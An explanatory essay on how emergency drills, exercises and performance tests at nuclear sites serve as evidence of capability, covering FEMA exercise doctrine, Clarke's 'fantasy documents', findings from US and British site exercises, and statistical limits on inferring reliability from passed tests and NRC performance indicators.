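# Drills, exercises and performance tests as evidence of emergency capability

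## Emergency plans and the kinds of test applied to them

In emergency drills and exercises, organisations that run dangerous technology practise their emergency plans and try to show a regulator that the plans would work. An American nuclear operator, for instance, undertakes to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the instruments showing one, and to notify state and local governments within 15 minutes of declaring it. To meet these deadlines at three in the morning, someone on shift has to notice the reading, believe it and match it to the right threshold. Someone with the authority to declare an emergency has to be reachable and willing to do so, and a county official has to answer the phone.

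### What a plan contains, and what reading it can settle

The two time limits come from *Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator of civil nuclear power, lists what an emergency plan must contain. Much of the list concerns who takes charge, who deals with outside authorities and who estimates the radiation dose beyond the fence. The plan also sets emergency action levels, which are instrument readings or events at which the operator must declare one of four classes of emergency, from a "notification of unusual events" up to a "general emergency". It also covers equipment, training and recovery, as well as how to alert staff, officials and the public and how to protect people on site during an armed attack. The operator must also estimate how long it would take to evacuate each sector of the surrounding zone,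 which is generally about ten miles in radius. It must redo the estimate if population growth lengthens the longest evacuation time by 25 per cent or 30 minutes, whichever is less.

A reader can check much of an emergency plan without leaving a desk. A plan that gives one shift worker two urgent duties in the same ten minutes is clearly wrong, and the NRC asks operators for a detailed analysis of such conflicts. But reading the plan won't establish whether the worker knows the duty, whether the telephone list is current, or whether the bus drivers would come.

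American regulators judge whether a plan is adequate separately from whether it can be carried out. In an older rulemaking text, the NRC undertook to judge whether plans were "adequate and capable of being implemented". The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) still makes both findings for plans outside the plant fence, under an agreement with the NRC printed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Reviewers can judge most of a plan's adequacy by reading it, but they learn much less that way about whether it can be carried out. Under the eCFR's *Emergency plans*, the NRC normally issues no operating licence for a new reactor until it finds reasonable assurance that protective measures "can and will be taken". The word "will" requires a prediction about what people do under stress, and a written plan is weak evidence for that prediction.

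The public is in a worse position than the regulator because it may not have the plan. *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, draws on the plan for the Hatch plant in Georgia, which the group obtained through a Freedom of Information Act request. Some secrecy is deliberate and sensible. For example, the NRC wants a plan to note that officials have a way to authenticate emergency messages, but not to explain how it works.

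### From discussion to live performance

FEMA's general doctrine for such tests, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), sorts them into seven types. Four are based on discussion. A seminar teaches people about a plan, a workshop drafts one, a tabletop exercise takes a group through a scenario, and a game lets players make decisions under rules and see the consequences. The other three (drill, functional exercise and full-scale exercise) involve a response in real time. FEMA calls all seven "exercises", but for weighing evidence it is more helpful to use "drill" for a test of one task or function and "exercise" for a test that makes several functions or organisations work together.

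FEMA's seven do not include two tests that are very important at high-hazard sites. One is the force-on-force exercise, a mock armed attack on a guarded site. The other is the no-notice test, whose date or content the people tested do not know.

| Test | What people do | What actually operates | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss a scenario and state what they would do | Nothing | Whether they could do it, and how fast |
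| Drill | Carry out one task, such as a muster or a notification call | The staff and equipment for that task | The joins between that task and the others |
| Functional exercise | Run command posts in real time against a stream of messages | Management, communications, decisions | The movement of crews and vehicles, usually simulated |
| Full-scale exercise | Deploy crews and equipment, often from several organisations | Command posts plus people and vehicles in the field | The hazard itself, and the fear that comes with it |
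| Force-on-force exercise | Defend a site against a mock attack team | The guards, their positions and their tactics | Live fire and real casualties |
| No-notice test | Any of the above, without warning | Staff and equipment in whatever state the test finds them | Whatever the underlying test leaves out |

An emergency plan may promise to notify the county within 15 minutes, and each type of exercise tests that promise differently. In a tabletop exercise, the shift supervisor only says that she would ring the county, so an outdated phone number could go unnoticed. In a drill she makes the call and is timed, but she has nothing else to do at that moment; FEMA lists "performance in isolation" among the characteristics of a drill. In a functional exercise she must make the call while engineers want a decision, a second alarm has come in, and the county's own emergency centre is busy. The county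 sends out vehicles in response only in a full-scale exercise. FEMA describes this type as typically the most complex and resource-intensive, so organisations can't hold one often. American nuclear plants go through federally evaluated exercises every two years, according to the NRC's *Emergency Exercise Schedule*.

The table is not a ranking. A tabletop exercise costs little and is good at exposing faults that timing can't detect, such as two agencies each assuming that the other will order the evacuation. However, it can't support a claim about speed or skill.

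Unlike the other formats, a force-on-force exercise has an opponent. Mock attackers look for weaknesses, such as an unguarded door, and try to make the defenders' plan fail. A no-notice test is better thought of as a condition that organisers can attach to any of the other formats. Participants don't know when the test is coming, so they cannot put the best crew on the roster and charge the radios the night before.

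### Who runs a test, and what happens afterwards

In an exercise, participants (FEMA calls them players) respond to the simulated emergency. Controllers run the scenario and keep it safe. Evaluators watch, record and score the response.

The controllers work from a timeline of injects, the messages or events that move the scenario along. Each entry in FEMA's version gives the time, sender, recipient, message and response the planners expect. Some controllers sit in a "simulation cell" and play everyone who isn't taking part, so when a participant phones the hospital, a controller answers.

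FEMA also provides for a "contingency inject", which a controller delivers when a key participant has not done the expected thing, to give another opportunity to meet the objective. If our shift supervisor forgets the county, a second message can jog her memory. This is reasonable on the day, since a hundred other people may be waiting for that call before they can practise anything. But an evaluator who then writes down "county notified" has thrown away the most important finding of the morning. The record needs to show whether the action came unprompted. (Writing a whole scenario around the expected answers, or scripting, is the same problem on a larger scale.)

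Under FEMA's scheme, evaluators should have expertise in the function they observe, and the lead evaluator is a full member of the exercise planning team. The lead evaluator therefore knows the objectives well, but is somewhat less independent of the people who want the exercise to succeed.

Each exercise cycle begins with planners choosing objectives and writing a scenario. Participants act it out from a declared start to a declared end, then review it on the spot in a discussion that emergency managers call a hotwash, while controllers and evaluators hold their own debrief. Evaluators compare what happened with what the plan called for, look for the cause of any difference, and draft an after-action report, which records what the exercise showed and what must be corrected.

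FEMA scores performance against "capability targets", each of which specifies a task, a size and a time. A city might, for example, aim to contain hazardous releases at three sites within two hours. Such a specific target makes failure easy to recognise, but organisations set their own numbers, so a city that allows itself six hours will score better than an equally equipped city that allows two. The tested organisations also have a say in the findings. Their senior leaders review and confirm the observations in the draft report before a meeting to seek consensus on strengths, weaknesses, corrective actions, deadlines and the people responsible.

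Correction is supposed to lead to a retest, but FEMA's doctrine makes the retest partly optional. It asks organisations to track each corrective action to completion and to decide which actions require validation through further exercises. FEMA's model of a well-written corrective action concerns a fictional "Central City", where responders to chemical spills are confused about who does what, and the remedy is a seminar. FEMA describes seminars as lecture-based, with limited interaction from participants. Central City could mark the action complete on the day of the lecture, but only another drill or exercise would show whether its fire and police services still get in each other's way.

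### Training people and testing them

Organisations run drills and exercises both to test their emergency arrangements and to train staff, and official texts tend to put the two purposes in one sentence. The NRC's rule, quoted in the Federal Register (2005), requires exercises to test procedures, equipment, communications networks and the public notification system, and to ensure that staff are familiar with their duties. According to a 1996 handbook from the US Department of Energy (DOE), drill programmes provide both training and evaluation, and drills should have evaluation criteria.

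Exercises with the same name can serve different purposes. In another handbook, from 1999, the DOE uses drills to build and maintain skill and calls for annual tabletop exercises as tests. FEMA instead wants facilitators to remind participants in a tabletop exercise that they are in a "no-fault environment", which encourages them to talk but makes the exercise a poor way to grade them.

When the NRC cut back its requirement for annual exercises in 1996, one objection was that there would be fewer opportunities both to test current staff and to train new ones. The NRC disagreed, pointing to the drills that operators would still have to hold between exercises, at least one of which had to combine some of the principal emergency functions. This reply is fairly convincing about training but less so about testing, because a drill that the operator designs and runs for its own staff gives an outsider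 much less evidence than an exercise that federal evaluators attend.

Training and performance testing are hard to combine because they require opposite behaviour from the people in charge. A trainer explains the scenario beforehand, stops play when somebody goes wrong, gives a hint and runs it again, and succeeds if people are better at the end than they were at the start. A performance test is a drill or exercise scored against a stated standard to judge capability. The score should reflect how good people were at the start, under the conditions in which a real emergency would occur, so every hint distorts it. A plant that rehearses its crews for weeks before a graded exercise ends up with better crews, but the grade overstates what the same crews could have done in an ordinary month.

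A workable compromise is to score an unaided first attempt, then stop, coach and repeat. A single unaided pass is still only one trial, so it is weak statistical evidence.

### Clarke's fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), argued that some plans serve to convince audiences that dangerous systems are safe and that experts are in charge, rather than to be carried out. He called them "fantasy documents". In an excerpt published by the University of Chicago Press, he recounts that the phrase came to him on a research trip to Alaska. In the public library of Valdez, where the trans-Alaska oil pipeline ends, he found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

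Clarke is concerned with disasters so rare or so large that nobody has the experience to plan for them, and with how organisations hide this. Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's book, regards the account of that concealment as perhaps its key contribution. Electrical utilities deal with storms all the time but hardly ever with reactor accidents, so they applied the plans that had worked for storms to reactors. The similarity makes the reactor plans look as if they were based on experience when they are not. Planners for crowded Long Island had to assume that hundreds of thousands of people could get out, and that emergency workers would stay at their posts when their own families were in danger. Clarke and Perrow, writing about the Shoreham nuclear station, described such plans as often "wildly unrealistic" and saw them as one reason why organisations that run high-risk technology fail to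 learn.

The US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war laid down lines of command, successors for staff who died, and means of transport. In the early 1980s, members of a congressional committee asked who would be left to write the letters. The Postal Service could have drilled this plan and passed, because staff can rehearse a line of succession. But the plan assumed that people would still be sending mail, and a test whose scenario makes the same assumption cannot show that it is wrong.

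In Guillén's reading of Clarke, fantasy documents arise from conflict among companies, regulators, local governments, courts, protest groups and the press. Clarke does not blame them on cynical executives alone. When a regulator insists on a plan for something nobody knows how to do, an organization is likely to write one anyway.

Defenders of emergency planning reply that it has value even when nobody follows the plan. Clarke partly agrees, since Guillén reports that he reviews several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the harm. But those cases support only realistic plans, and the defenders' claim is meant to cover unrealistic ones too. The work required to write a plan is better support for the claim. American nuclear operators, for example, must agree their initial emergency action levels with state and local authorities and review them together every year. Even if an accident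 matches none of the planned scenarios, a county official will know what a "general emergency" is and will have met the person declaring it.

This seems right, but it defends the activity without supporting the promise. Residents were told that they could get out in time, and what they have gained is officials who know each other better, which is still worth having. The plans may also do harm. Guillén complains that Clarke wavers between saying that fantasy documents change nothing and saying that they do harm by leading people who believe in the plan to relax their vigilance and neglect prevention. Guillén suspects that the second view is correct but finds that the book does not properly support it.

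An exercise can expose the failures in an emergency plan, but it also produces documents of its own. Birkland (2009) argued in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that the "lessons learned" reports which follow real disasters are often fantasy documents too, written to prove that somebody in authority has "done something". An after-action report on an exercise can serve the same purpose, most easily when the organisation has chosen the scenario, set the target and agreed the wording. The report is more credible when the exercise could have failed in front of observers with no stake in the result, and when a later test has checked that the problems were fixed.

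## What a passed or failed test proves

Some faults in an emergency organisation appear only when people try to carry out the plan. In June 2025 staff at the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research site, held a two-day exercise simulating a wildfire. Under federal rules the responsible official had 15 minutes from identifying the fire to decide whether it counted as an emergency. The official found the right rule in time but concluded that the fire did not meet it, because it posed no "imminent threat to substantial structures". Authority then passed to the emergency director, who declared an emergency within minutes, without any new information. By then 66 minutes had passed, according to the Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of the Idaho National Laboratory Emergency Management 2025 Annual Exercise* (2026). Someone reading the procedures might have suspected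 that "imminent" was open to interpretation, but could not have known that this would delay the declaration by most of an hour.

Delays had more serious simulated consequences in a September 2024 exercise at Harwell, a nuclear site in Oxfordshire. *Harwell* (2025), a report by Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes delays so long that responders could not attend to the casualties. The inspectors judged that somebody could have died in a real emergency.

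Handovers between teams are another weak point. Under Idaho's procedures, the emergency director is responsible for sending out one consolidated set of notifications when an incident affects several facilities. The exercise log recorded that the director accepted this job. Seven notifications then went out, four of them from individual facilities without the director's approval. One facility manager tried to send a form to the director first, but the software could not pass forms between control centres, so the manager sent it straight to the outside agencies. Apparently nobody had noticed that the software did not allow what the procedure required.

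Equipment can be on the inventory and still not work. In September 2025 the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository for radioactive waste in New Mexico, rehearsed its response to a roof collapse. On paper, the team that estimates where contamination will spread had its computers, software and full complement of experts, but its weather display wasn't working. The team spent a good deal of effort trying to fix it before someone phoned the shift manager for the readings. The Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of the 2025 Annual Full-participation Emergency Management Exercise* (2026) also found that only one member of the team, who happened to be present, could open the database of stored waste.

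Unclear authority is a less clear-cut example of a fault that only an exercise reveals, because documents sometimes reveal it too. Two contractors run facilities at Idaho, and no single position had authority over the whole response. Under their agreement, one only supports the other in an incident at the other's facilities, so a careful reader could have found the gap. The exercise showed its practical effect when a local control centre closed the entire site to incoming traffic without consulting the director. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Springfields Works* (2024) reports that, in an exercise at Springfields, a British nuclear fuel works, the supporting services could not tell how command worked at the forward control point. Communications with the off-site coordinating centre failed in the same exercise.

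Finally, actions that are sensible one at a time can interfere with one another. Within four minutes, Idaho's responders told outside agencies both that workers at one facility were evacuating and that they were sheltering in place. In New Mexico, colleagues misunderstood the incident commander's decision about closing highways and closed more of them. The site then recommended a needless closure to outside agencies. Inspectors who watched mock attacks on nuclear plants advised operators on how guards move and identify targets, to reduce the risk that guards shoot each other. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Background on NRC's Force-on-Force Program* concludes that such exercises still turn up weaknesses "not readily observable through security plans".

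The Department of Energy (2026) reported weaknesses in communications, notifications and the validation of procedures at various high-hazard sites across its nuclear complex.

### Bayes' rule and a single result

A computer that doesn't work during a test is direct evidence of a fault. It is harder to infer from a pass that an organisation is capable. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how likely that is, by combining what an observer believed before the test with how often capable and incapable teams would each pass.

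Take some invented numbers, for illustration only. An inspector thinks there is a 0.7 probability that a team is capable. A capable team passes the test 95 per cent of the time, allowing for bad luck, and an incapable team passes 20 per cent of the time. After a pass, the probability that the team is capable is

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20) ≈ 0.92.

Among 1,000 such teams, 665 of the 700 capable ones would pass, and so would 60 of the 300 incapable ones. About 92% of the teams that passed would therefore be capable.

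Now suppose that the organisers script the test so heavily that an incapable team passes 90 per cent of the time. The capable teams do as well as before, but 270 incapable ones also pass, so the probability that a team is capable, given that it passed, is only about 0.71. The inspector learns almost nothing from a pass, because an incapable team would have been almost as likely to get one. This can happen without anyone cheating, and the team may still be excellent.

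| Invented test (starting probability 0.7) | Capable team passes | Incapable team passes | Probability capable after a pass | Probability capable after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscripted | 95% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Heavily scripted | 95% | 90% | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Extremely hard | 50% | 5% | 0.96 | 0.55 |

In the unscripted test, a failure gives the inspector much stronger evidence than a pass does. An incapable team is 16 times as likely as a capable one to fail (80 per cent against 5), while a capable team is only 4.75 times as likely as an incapable one to pass (95 against 20). In general, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass whenever an incapable team is more likely to pass than a capable team is to fail. Most exercises probably meet this condition, because organisers set them at a level that a competent team should manage, and a weak team can pass through luck, a helpful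 inject or an easy scenario.

When a test is so hard that good teams often fail it, a pass becomes stronger evidence than a failure. Jackson and McKay (2011), in *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, compare such exercises to running a machine at high temperature to make it break sooner. They recommend these exercises for finding weak links, but warn that failure under a load far beyond what the system was built for may be poor evidence of how it would handle smaller incidents.

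A flaw in the exercise can also cause a failure. The NRC calls the result of a mock attack "indeterminate" when an anomaly, such as a serious error by the controllers, has skewed it. A flaw in the exercise may also have contributed to the Idaho delay. In a real fire the official would have had live video with a zoom and might have decided sooner, but on the first day the organisers supplied no pictures in its place. The finding probably still holds, since the director reached the opposite decision on the same information.

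After Harwell's failure, the regulator required an improvement programme and another demonstration, which the site held in May 2025. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Harwell* (2025), a second report under the same title, judged the response adequate and found enough evidence to close the issue. If the team had not changed, one failure and one pass would leave the probability that it was capable at about 0.41, using the invented numbers for an unscripted test. That is well below the starting probability, so the case for closing such an issue has to rest mainly on evidence that the improvement programme changed something, with the new pass as support.

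### How many passes would be enough

People outside an organisation mostly want to know how likely it is to respond properly in an emergency. *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness* (Jackson, 2008) calls this "response reliability". Counting passed tests is the obvious way to estimate it, but the estimate requires a surprisingly large number of passes.

If a team has a probability p of failing any one test, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. An observer who sees n passes and no failures can ask how large p could be while still giving such a run a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives

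p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a team has passed every test, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on its failure rate is about 78 per cent after two tests and about 63 per cent after three. A team that fails most of its tests could quite easily pass two in a row. Lowering the bound to less than 5 per cent takes 59 passes without a failure. At the American rate of one federally evaluated exercise every two years, a nuclear plant would need more than a century to complete them.

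Doctors use a shortcut for the same calculation, the "rule of three", which puts the bound at roughly 3/n after n trials without a failure. The statistician Hanley described it in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything Alright?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons who might otherwise conclude from a run of untroubled operations that a technique is safe. The shortcut works for large numbers, but for three exercises it gives a useless bound of 100 per cent.

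A bound of 78 per cent is the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably open, not a best guess of how often the team will fail. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that such bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". They want analysts to start from what they already know. An analyst who assumes no prior knowledge still has to choose among several ways of representing that. After two passes, one standard "uninformative" starting point (a uniform prior) gives an expected failure rate of 25 per cent, and another (the Jeffreys prior) gives about 17 per cent. Because the result of so few tests depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions, the analyst should state them and base them on evidence such as maintenance records, staff turnover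 or the results of smaller drills.

### One site and the whole fleet

Pooling many sites gives a larger sample, but even the fleet-wide failure rate is a rough estimate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission held 33 mock attacks at 18 American nuclear sites in 2025 and judged the defence ineffective in two of them, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. That is a failure rate of 6 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent interval of about 0.7 to 20 per cent. If the one "marginal" result also counts as a failure, the rate becomes 9 per cent and the interval about 2 to 24 per cent.

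A resident near one plant can't judge from the fleet-wide rate how good that plant's guards are. If each plant held one exercise, a fleet of 100 plants that would each fail 6 per cent of their tests would produce about six failures, and so would a fleet in which six plants always fail and the other 94 never do. In the second fleet, though, it matters a great deal which plant one lives beside. Two exercises at each site would help to distinguish the fleets, because every failing plant in the second would fail twice. The NRC plans two exercises for each inspection, but it keeps further details of the results in a non-public enclosure, so outsiders can't tell whether the two ineffective results came from the same site.

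The pooled figure can still serve as the informed starting point that Winkler and his colleagues recommend, provided that the sites are fairly alike. In that case, 6 per cent is a better guide to a given plant than the bound of 78 per cent derived from that plant's own two results. The fleet average is much less informative about any one site if the sites differ widely in layout, staffing and management, and two exercises per site are too few to establish how alike they are.

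The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted no ineffective exercises in 2024 and two in 2025, but this rise is not evidence that plant security got worse. The annual count has stayed between zero and two since 2018, with a total of eight over the eight years. If the true average were one a year, chance alone would produce two or more in about one year out of four.

### A chosen crew on a chosen day

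All these calculations assume a kind of sampling that exercise programmes don't provide. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, says the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of the outcome. Two mock attacks on the same plant in the same week, against the same defensive strategy, are hardly independent. The probability is also unlikely to stay constant over longer periods, since staff leave and equipment ages.

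In May 2025, inspectors watched the annual exercise at Aldermaston, a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2025) judged the arrangements they examined, including casualty management, adequate. After the next exercise, eleven months later, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2026) found shortfalls in casualty management and mustering, rated the site Amber ("seek improvement") and required it to demonstrate the mustering again. The inspectors considered the later scenario highly challenging. Two results cannot show whether the arrangements had deteriorated, the later scenario was harder, or the crew had performed unusually well in 2025.

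Regulators often want to test a very broad claim. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Sellafield* (2025) describes an inspection meant to judge whether the operator of Britain's Sellafield site could put its emergency arrangements into effect "at any time". The inspectors' evidence was one exercise in May. To support a claim about "any time", the shifts, seasons and types of accident tested would have to be chosen at random, but exercise planners choose nearly all of these themselves.

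They usually have good reasons. During a mock attack an American plant keeps its normal guard force on duty and fields a second one for the exercise, because somebody has to protect the actual reactor. But the guards under test are then not simply whoever was on shift. The NRC cancelled two mock attacks in 2025 because of bad weather, which is sensible for safety and leaves the record with less information about fighting in bad weather. Idaho's organisers simulated the fire department's response so that the real crews would be free for a real fire. (A routine ambulance call held up the exercise for 40 minutes anyway.)

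Artificialities, the ways in which an exercise differs from a real event, can make a particular result worthless as evidence. In New Mexico, several workers whom the organisers had excused from the exercise heard the alarm and left the mine with the participants. This confused the head count, and eventually a controller issued an inject stating that everyone underground was accounted for. The exercise could continue, but it no longer tested whether the site could count its people. Jackson and McKay likewise note that when a script forces a failure to happen, its occurrence is not evidence of how likely that failure is, although the way participants cope may be revealing.

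The choice of scenario matters most, and it doesn't always make the test easier. Harwell agreed its scenario with the regulator in advance and Springfields proposed its own, yet both sites did badly. In the mock attacks of 2025, NRC inspectors designed scenarios to test each plant's potential weaknesses, which should produce more failures than choosing attacks at random. A rested crew and fair weather make failure less likely. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so the 6 per cent failure rate is not an estimate of how often a real attack would succeed. More exercises of the same kind would narrow the interval around that figure without removing the bias.

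The size of the incident also limits what a test proves. Jackson and McKay argue that reliability is a curve rather than a single number, because a response system that copes with small incidents almost every time becomes less dependable as incidents approach its maximum capacity. The New Mexico site planned its 2025 exercise partly to prove that it had fixed a fault in its emergency operations found in 2023. The site performed adequately, but the Department of Energy's assessors objected that the exercise scenario, a roof collapse, was simpler than the 2023 scenario and fell below the classes of emergency that would have tested the fix properly. They suggested either using a scenario demanding enough to validate the fix or demonstrating it in two exercises. A second pass would add evidence, but two easy exercises would still not show how reliable the site is near its maximum capacity.

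### What a pass rate leaves out

Exercise planners can fairly reply that they run exercises to find out what goes wrong, not to estimate a failure rate. One observation is enough to show that the weather display is broken or that the software can't forward a form, and the operator can repair both without waiting for 59 trials. A single exercise also tests dozens of tasks, so an overall pass or fail leaves out most of what the evaluators saw, including how close the result was. At Aldermaston in 2026, for example, the inspectors who rated the site Amber also praised its command and control.

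Jackson and McKay concede that one exercise is "essentially one observation" of the whole system, but they propose a method borrowed from engineering to make better use of the detail. Analysts map the parts of the response, list how each part could fail, and estimate how likely each failure is and how much it would reduce performance. In their example, a relief operation can feed 1,000 people for a week if all goes well. Poor coordination between agencies might cut that to 900, and several failures together to 600. With a pass mark of 1,000, shortfalls of 100 and 400 would both be recorded as the same result.

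Listing failures this way also lets analysts combine evidence from different kinds of exercises. Idaho rehearsed a wildfire and New Mexico a mine collapse, so their overall results are hard to compare. But assessors found that staff at both sites did not discuss the details of the emergency by telephone with the department's headquarters, which a federal order requires. Neither site's procedures included this step.

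The reply is convincing as a defence of holding exercises. It is less convincing as an answer to a resident who asks whether the plan will work, because a list of repaired faults does not show how many remain. An exercise can reveal only the faults that its design allows to occur. Vehicles cannot break down in a tabletop exercise, for example, and Jackson and McKay warn against drawing conclusions from the absence of failures that the scenario could not produce.

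Finding a fault also helps only if the organisation fixes it. In 2023 federal assessors found that the New Mexico site could not adequately warn the ranchers, hunters and campers who might be on the government land around it. The site responded by moving its emergency boundary inwards, from about 2,900 metres to about 1,000. This left local authorities responsible for warning those people, with no agreement on how they would do it. By 2025 the site had marked every corrective action complete, but the assessors judged the remedies ineffective for five of the eleven findings from 2023.

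## Nuclear emergency preparedness exercises

The American system of nuclear power plant exercises and drills is meant to find faults in emergency response and get them fixed. In federally evaluated exercises, the NRC judges the plant's operator, and FEMA judges the states and counties around the plant. Between these exercises, each operator keeps a running score of its performance in ordinary drills. If the NRC no longer has "reasonable assurance" that the response would protect people nearby, it can order the reactor to shut down.

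### From scenario to critique

The operator writes the scenario and must send it to the NRC at least 60 days before the exercise. A scenario might, for example, begin with a reactor coolant leak that grows over a morning and ends in a release of radioactive material. The operator and the local authorities also sign an extent-of-play agreement, which lists who will take part, at which facilities, and what they will only simulate.

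During an exercise, one crew works in a simulator of the control room while another runs the real reactor. The simulator shows pressure falling and radiation rising. Since nobody may touch the plant's valves, repair teams walk to the right place, show where they would get their protective equipment and talk through the job. A controller may give a field team a radiation reading only after the team has simulated measuring it. The NRC's *Reactor Safety—Emergency Preparedness* (2021), its general inspection procedure, states that participants must have "earned" such information. A controller who asks "Have you made the notification yet?" is prompting, and so is one whose facial expression reveals a mistake. The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), the procedure for the exercise held every two years, warns inspectors not to linger where a major decision is about to be made, because their presence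 could alert the staff.

At 9:00 the readings pass an emergency action level. The shift manager has until 9:15 to declare the right class of emergency, and she declares an "alert" at 9:10. The state and county must then receive at least the class of emergency by 9:25. If the county doesn't answer the call, the operator's critique should record the delay. Inspectors treat the delay as a breach only if the operator could have prevented it, for instance by keeping its telephone list up to date.

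Other staff now open the emergency centres, where engineers advise the control room, repair teams get their orders and managers deal with people outside the plant. Inspectors time each centre from the emergency declaration until it is ready to take over its duties.

When the leak becomes a "general emergency", the operator must recommend how to protect the public. The usual first recommendation is to evacuate everyone within two miles, plus people up to five miles downwind, an area that looks like a keyhole on a map. State and local officials make the final decision and may change the recommendation.

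FEMA's evaluators watch officials make decisions, write the public warning and send out monitoring teams. No residents leave home, so much of the physical response is tested on small samples. The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Oversight of Radiological Emergency Response Programs* (NUREG/CR-7195, 2015) describes how evaluators test the centres that check evacuees for contamination. They time each team on its first six simulated evacuees, then calculate whether the centre could check 20 per cent of the zone's population in about 12 hours. In a zone of 60,000 people, that would mean 1,000 people an hour. A test with six volunteers can show that staff know how to use the instrument, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform in the tenth hour of a real evacuation.

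After an exercise, the operator holds a formal critique and presents the results to its senior managers. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) make their own list of weaknesses but don't share it until the critique is over, because they are also testing whether the operator can find its own mistakes. If staff perform so badly that the plan would have failed in a real emergency, the NRC's 2021 procedure treats a failure to identify this in the critique as an inspection finding, but not the poor performance itself.

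I think this is a sensible incentive, since an operator punished for every mistake it admitted would admit fewer. But it means an inspection report with no findings can follow an exercise that went badly, so anyone who wants to know how the staff performed needs the critique as well.

### What follows a finding

The operator must correct weaknesses found in an exercise, and inspectors check for them again in later ones. The NRC tells inspectors not to assume from one repeated mistake that the correction failed, or from one success that it worked, since the success may have come from a single well-drilled team.

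Inspectors can also consider requiring a remedial exercise if staff knew too much beforehand, for example because the operator had rehearsed the same people on much of the same scenario. They can also consider one if the scenario, or the way controllers ran it, never gave staff the chance to show key skills, or if staff performed so poorly that the NRC has no basis for concluding that they have kept those skills.

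FEMA grades its findings about state and local authorities as Level 1 (formerly "deficiencies"), the more serious, or Level 2 (formerly "areas requiring corrective action"). If FEMA decides that an offsite plan is inadequate or that the authorities couldn't carry it out, the state has 120 days to fix the problem or agree on a timetable. Otherwise, FEMA may withdraw its approval, which passes the matter to the NRC. The NRC can give the operator another 120 days before deciding whether to shut down the reactor or take other action, but it may act sooner. According to the NRC's 2015 report, few offsite deficiencies lead to enforcement against operators.

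How severely evaluators grade an exercise seems to depend partly on where the plant is. The same report reviewed 288 after-action reports from 1999 to 2012. FEMA's New England region recorded an average of 11.2 areas requiring corrective action per exercise, compared with 1.03 in its southeastern region. An elevenfold difference suggests that the evaluators differed, though New England's counties may also have been worse prepared. Evaluators recorded one deficiency because a school evacuated its pupils earlier than the plan prescribed, and several because public warnings went out a few minutes late. The report questions whether such a short delay should start a process that can end in closing a power station.

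### The running score

One exercise every two years produces very little data, so the NRC also collects results from the operator's own drills. Each time staff have to classify an event, notify the authorities or recommend protective action in a drill, exercise or real emergency, it is an "opportunity", which counts as a success if they act accurately and on time. NEI 99-02, a guideline from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), applies the usual 15-minute limits to classification and notification, and allows another 15 minutes to develop a recommendation once the data are available.

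The Drill/Exercise Performance indicator is

100 × (accurate and timely actions) / (all opportunities),

over the previous eight quarters. A second indicator measures how many of the key emergency staff have recently taken part in a drill, exercise or real event. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), in effect since January 2025, gives these thresholds:

| Indicator, over eight quarters | Green | White | Yellow |
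|---|---|---|---|
| Drill/Exercise Performance: share of opportunities that staff handled accurately and on time | 90% or more | 70% to under 90% | Under 70% |
| Drill participation: share of key emergency staff who took part | 80% or more | 60% to under 80% | Under 60% |

In the Green band, the operator handles any correction under routine inspection. The NRC becomes more involved at White, and more so at Yellow. Neither indicator has a Red band, because the NRC had no way to link a particular score to a level of risk that would justify shutting a plant.

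The NRC estimates that a typical plant has about 60 opportunities a year, made up of 25 classifications, 25 notifications, five protective action recommendations and five notifications of those recommendations. Over eight quarters that makes 120. If staff get eight of them wrong, the score is 112/120, or 93.3 per cent, which is Green.

Now suppose the staff get every one of the ten recommendations wrong and everything else right. The score is 110/120, or 91.7 per cent, and the plant is still Green. For two years, every time a drill reached the point of advising the county how to protect its residents, the advice was wrong or late, and the indicator did not register a problem. (The NRC's estimate contains a slip. It counts 96 opportunities from shift training over two years where its own assumptions give 48. With that corrected, the plant has 104 opportunities, including seven recommendations,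 and failing all seven would leave it at 93.3 per cent.)

The NRC originally planned separate indicators for classifications, notifications and recommendations, but found that each would have too few opportunities. It also reasoned that all of these tasks depend on the same training, procedures and corrections. This reasoning fits a plant whose training is poor in every area, though it fits less well when a crew is good at filling in a form and making a call but bad at working out where a plume will go. Publishing the recommendation results next to the combined score would reveal that weakness, even if ten results are too few for a reliable percentage.

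Adding drills can also dilute the effect of a failure on the score. Suppose staff get all eight opportunities wrong in one full-scale drill and make no other mistakes in the period. With 60 opportunities, the plant scores 86.7 per cent and turns White, but with 120 it scores 93.3 per cent and stays Green. The NRC considered limiting how many opportunities could count but decided against it, because it wants operators to respond to a falling score by holding more drills. That is a fair argument about training, but it makes the score a weaker measure, because simple drills can raise it more easily than fixing whatever went wrong in the difficult one.

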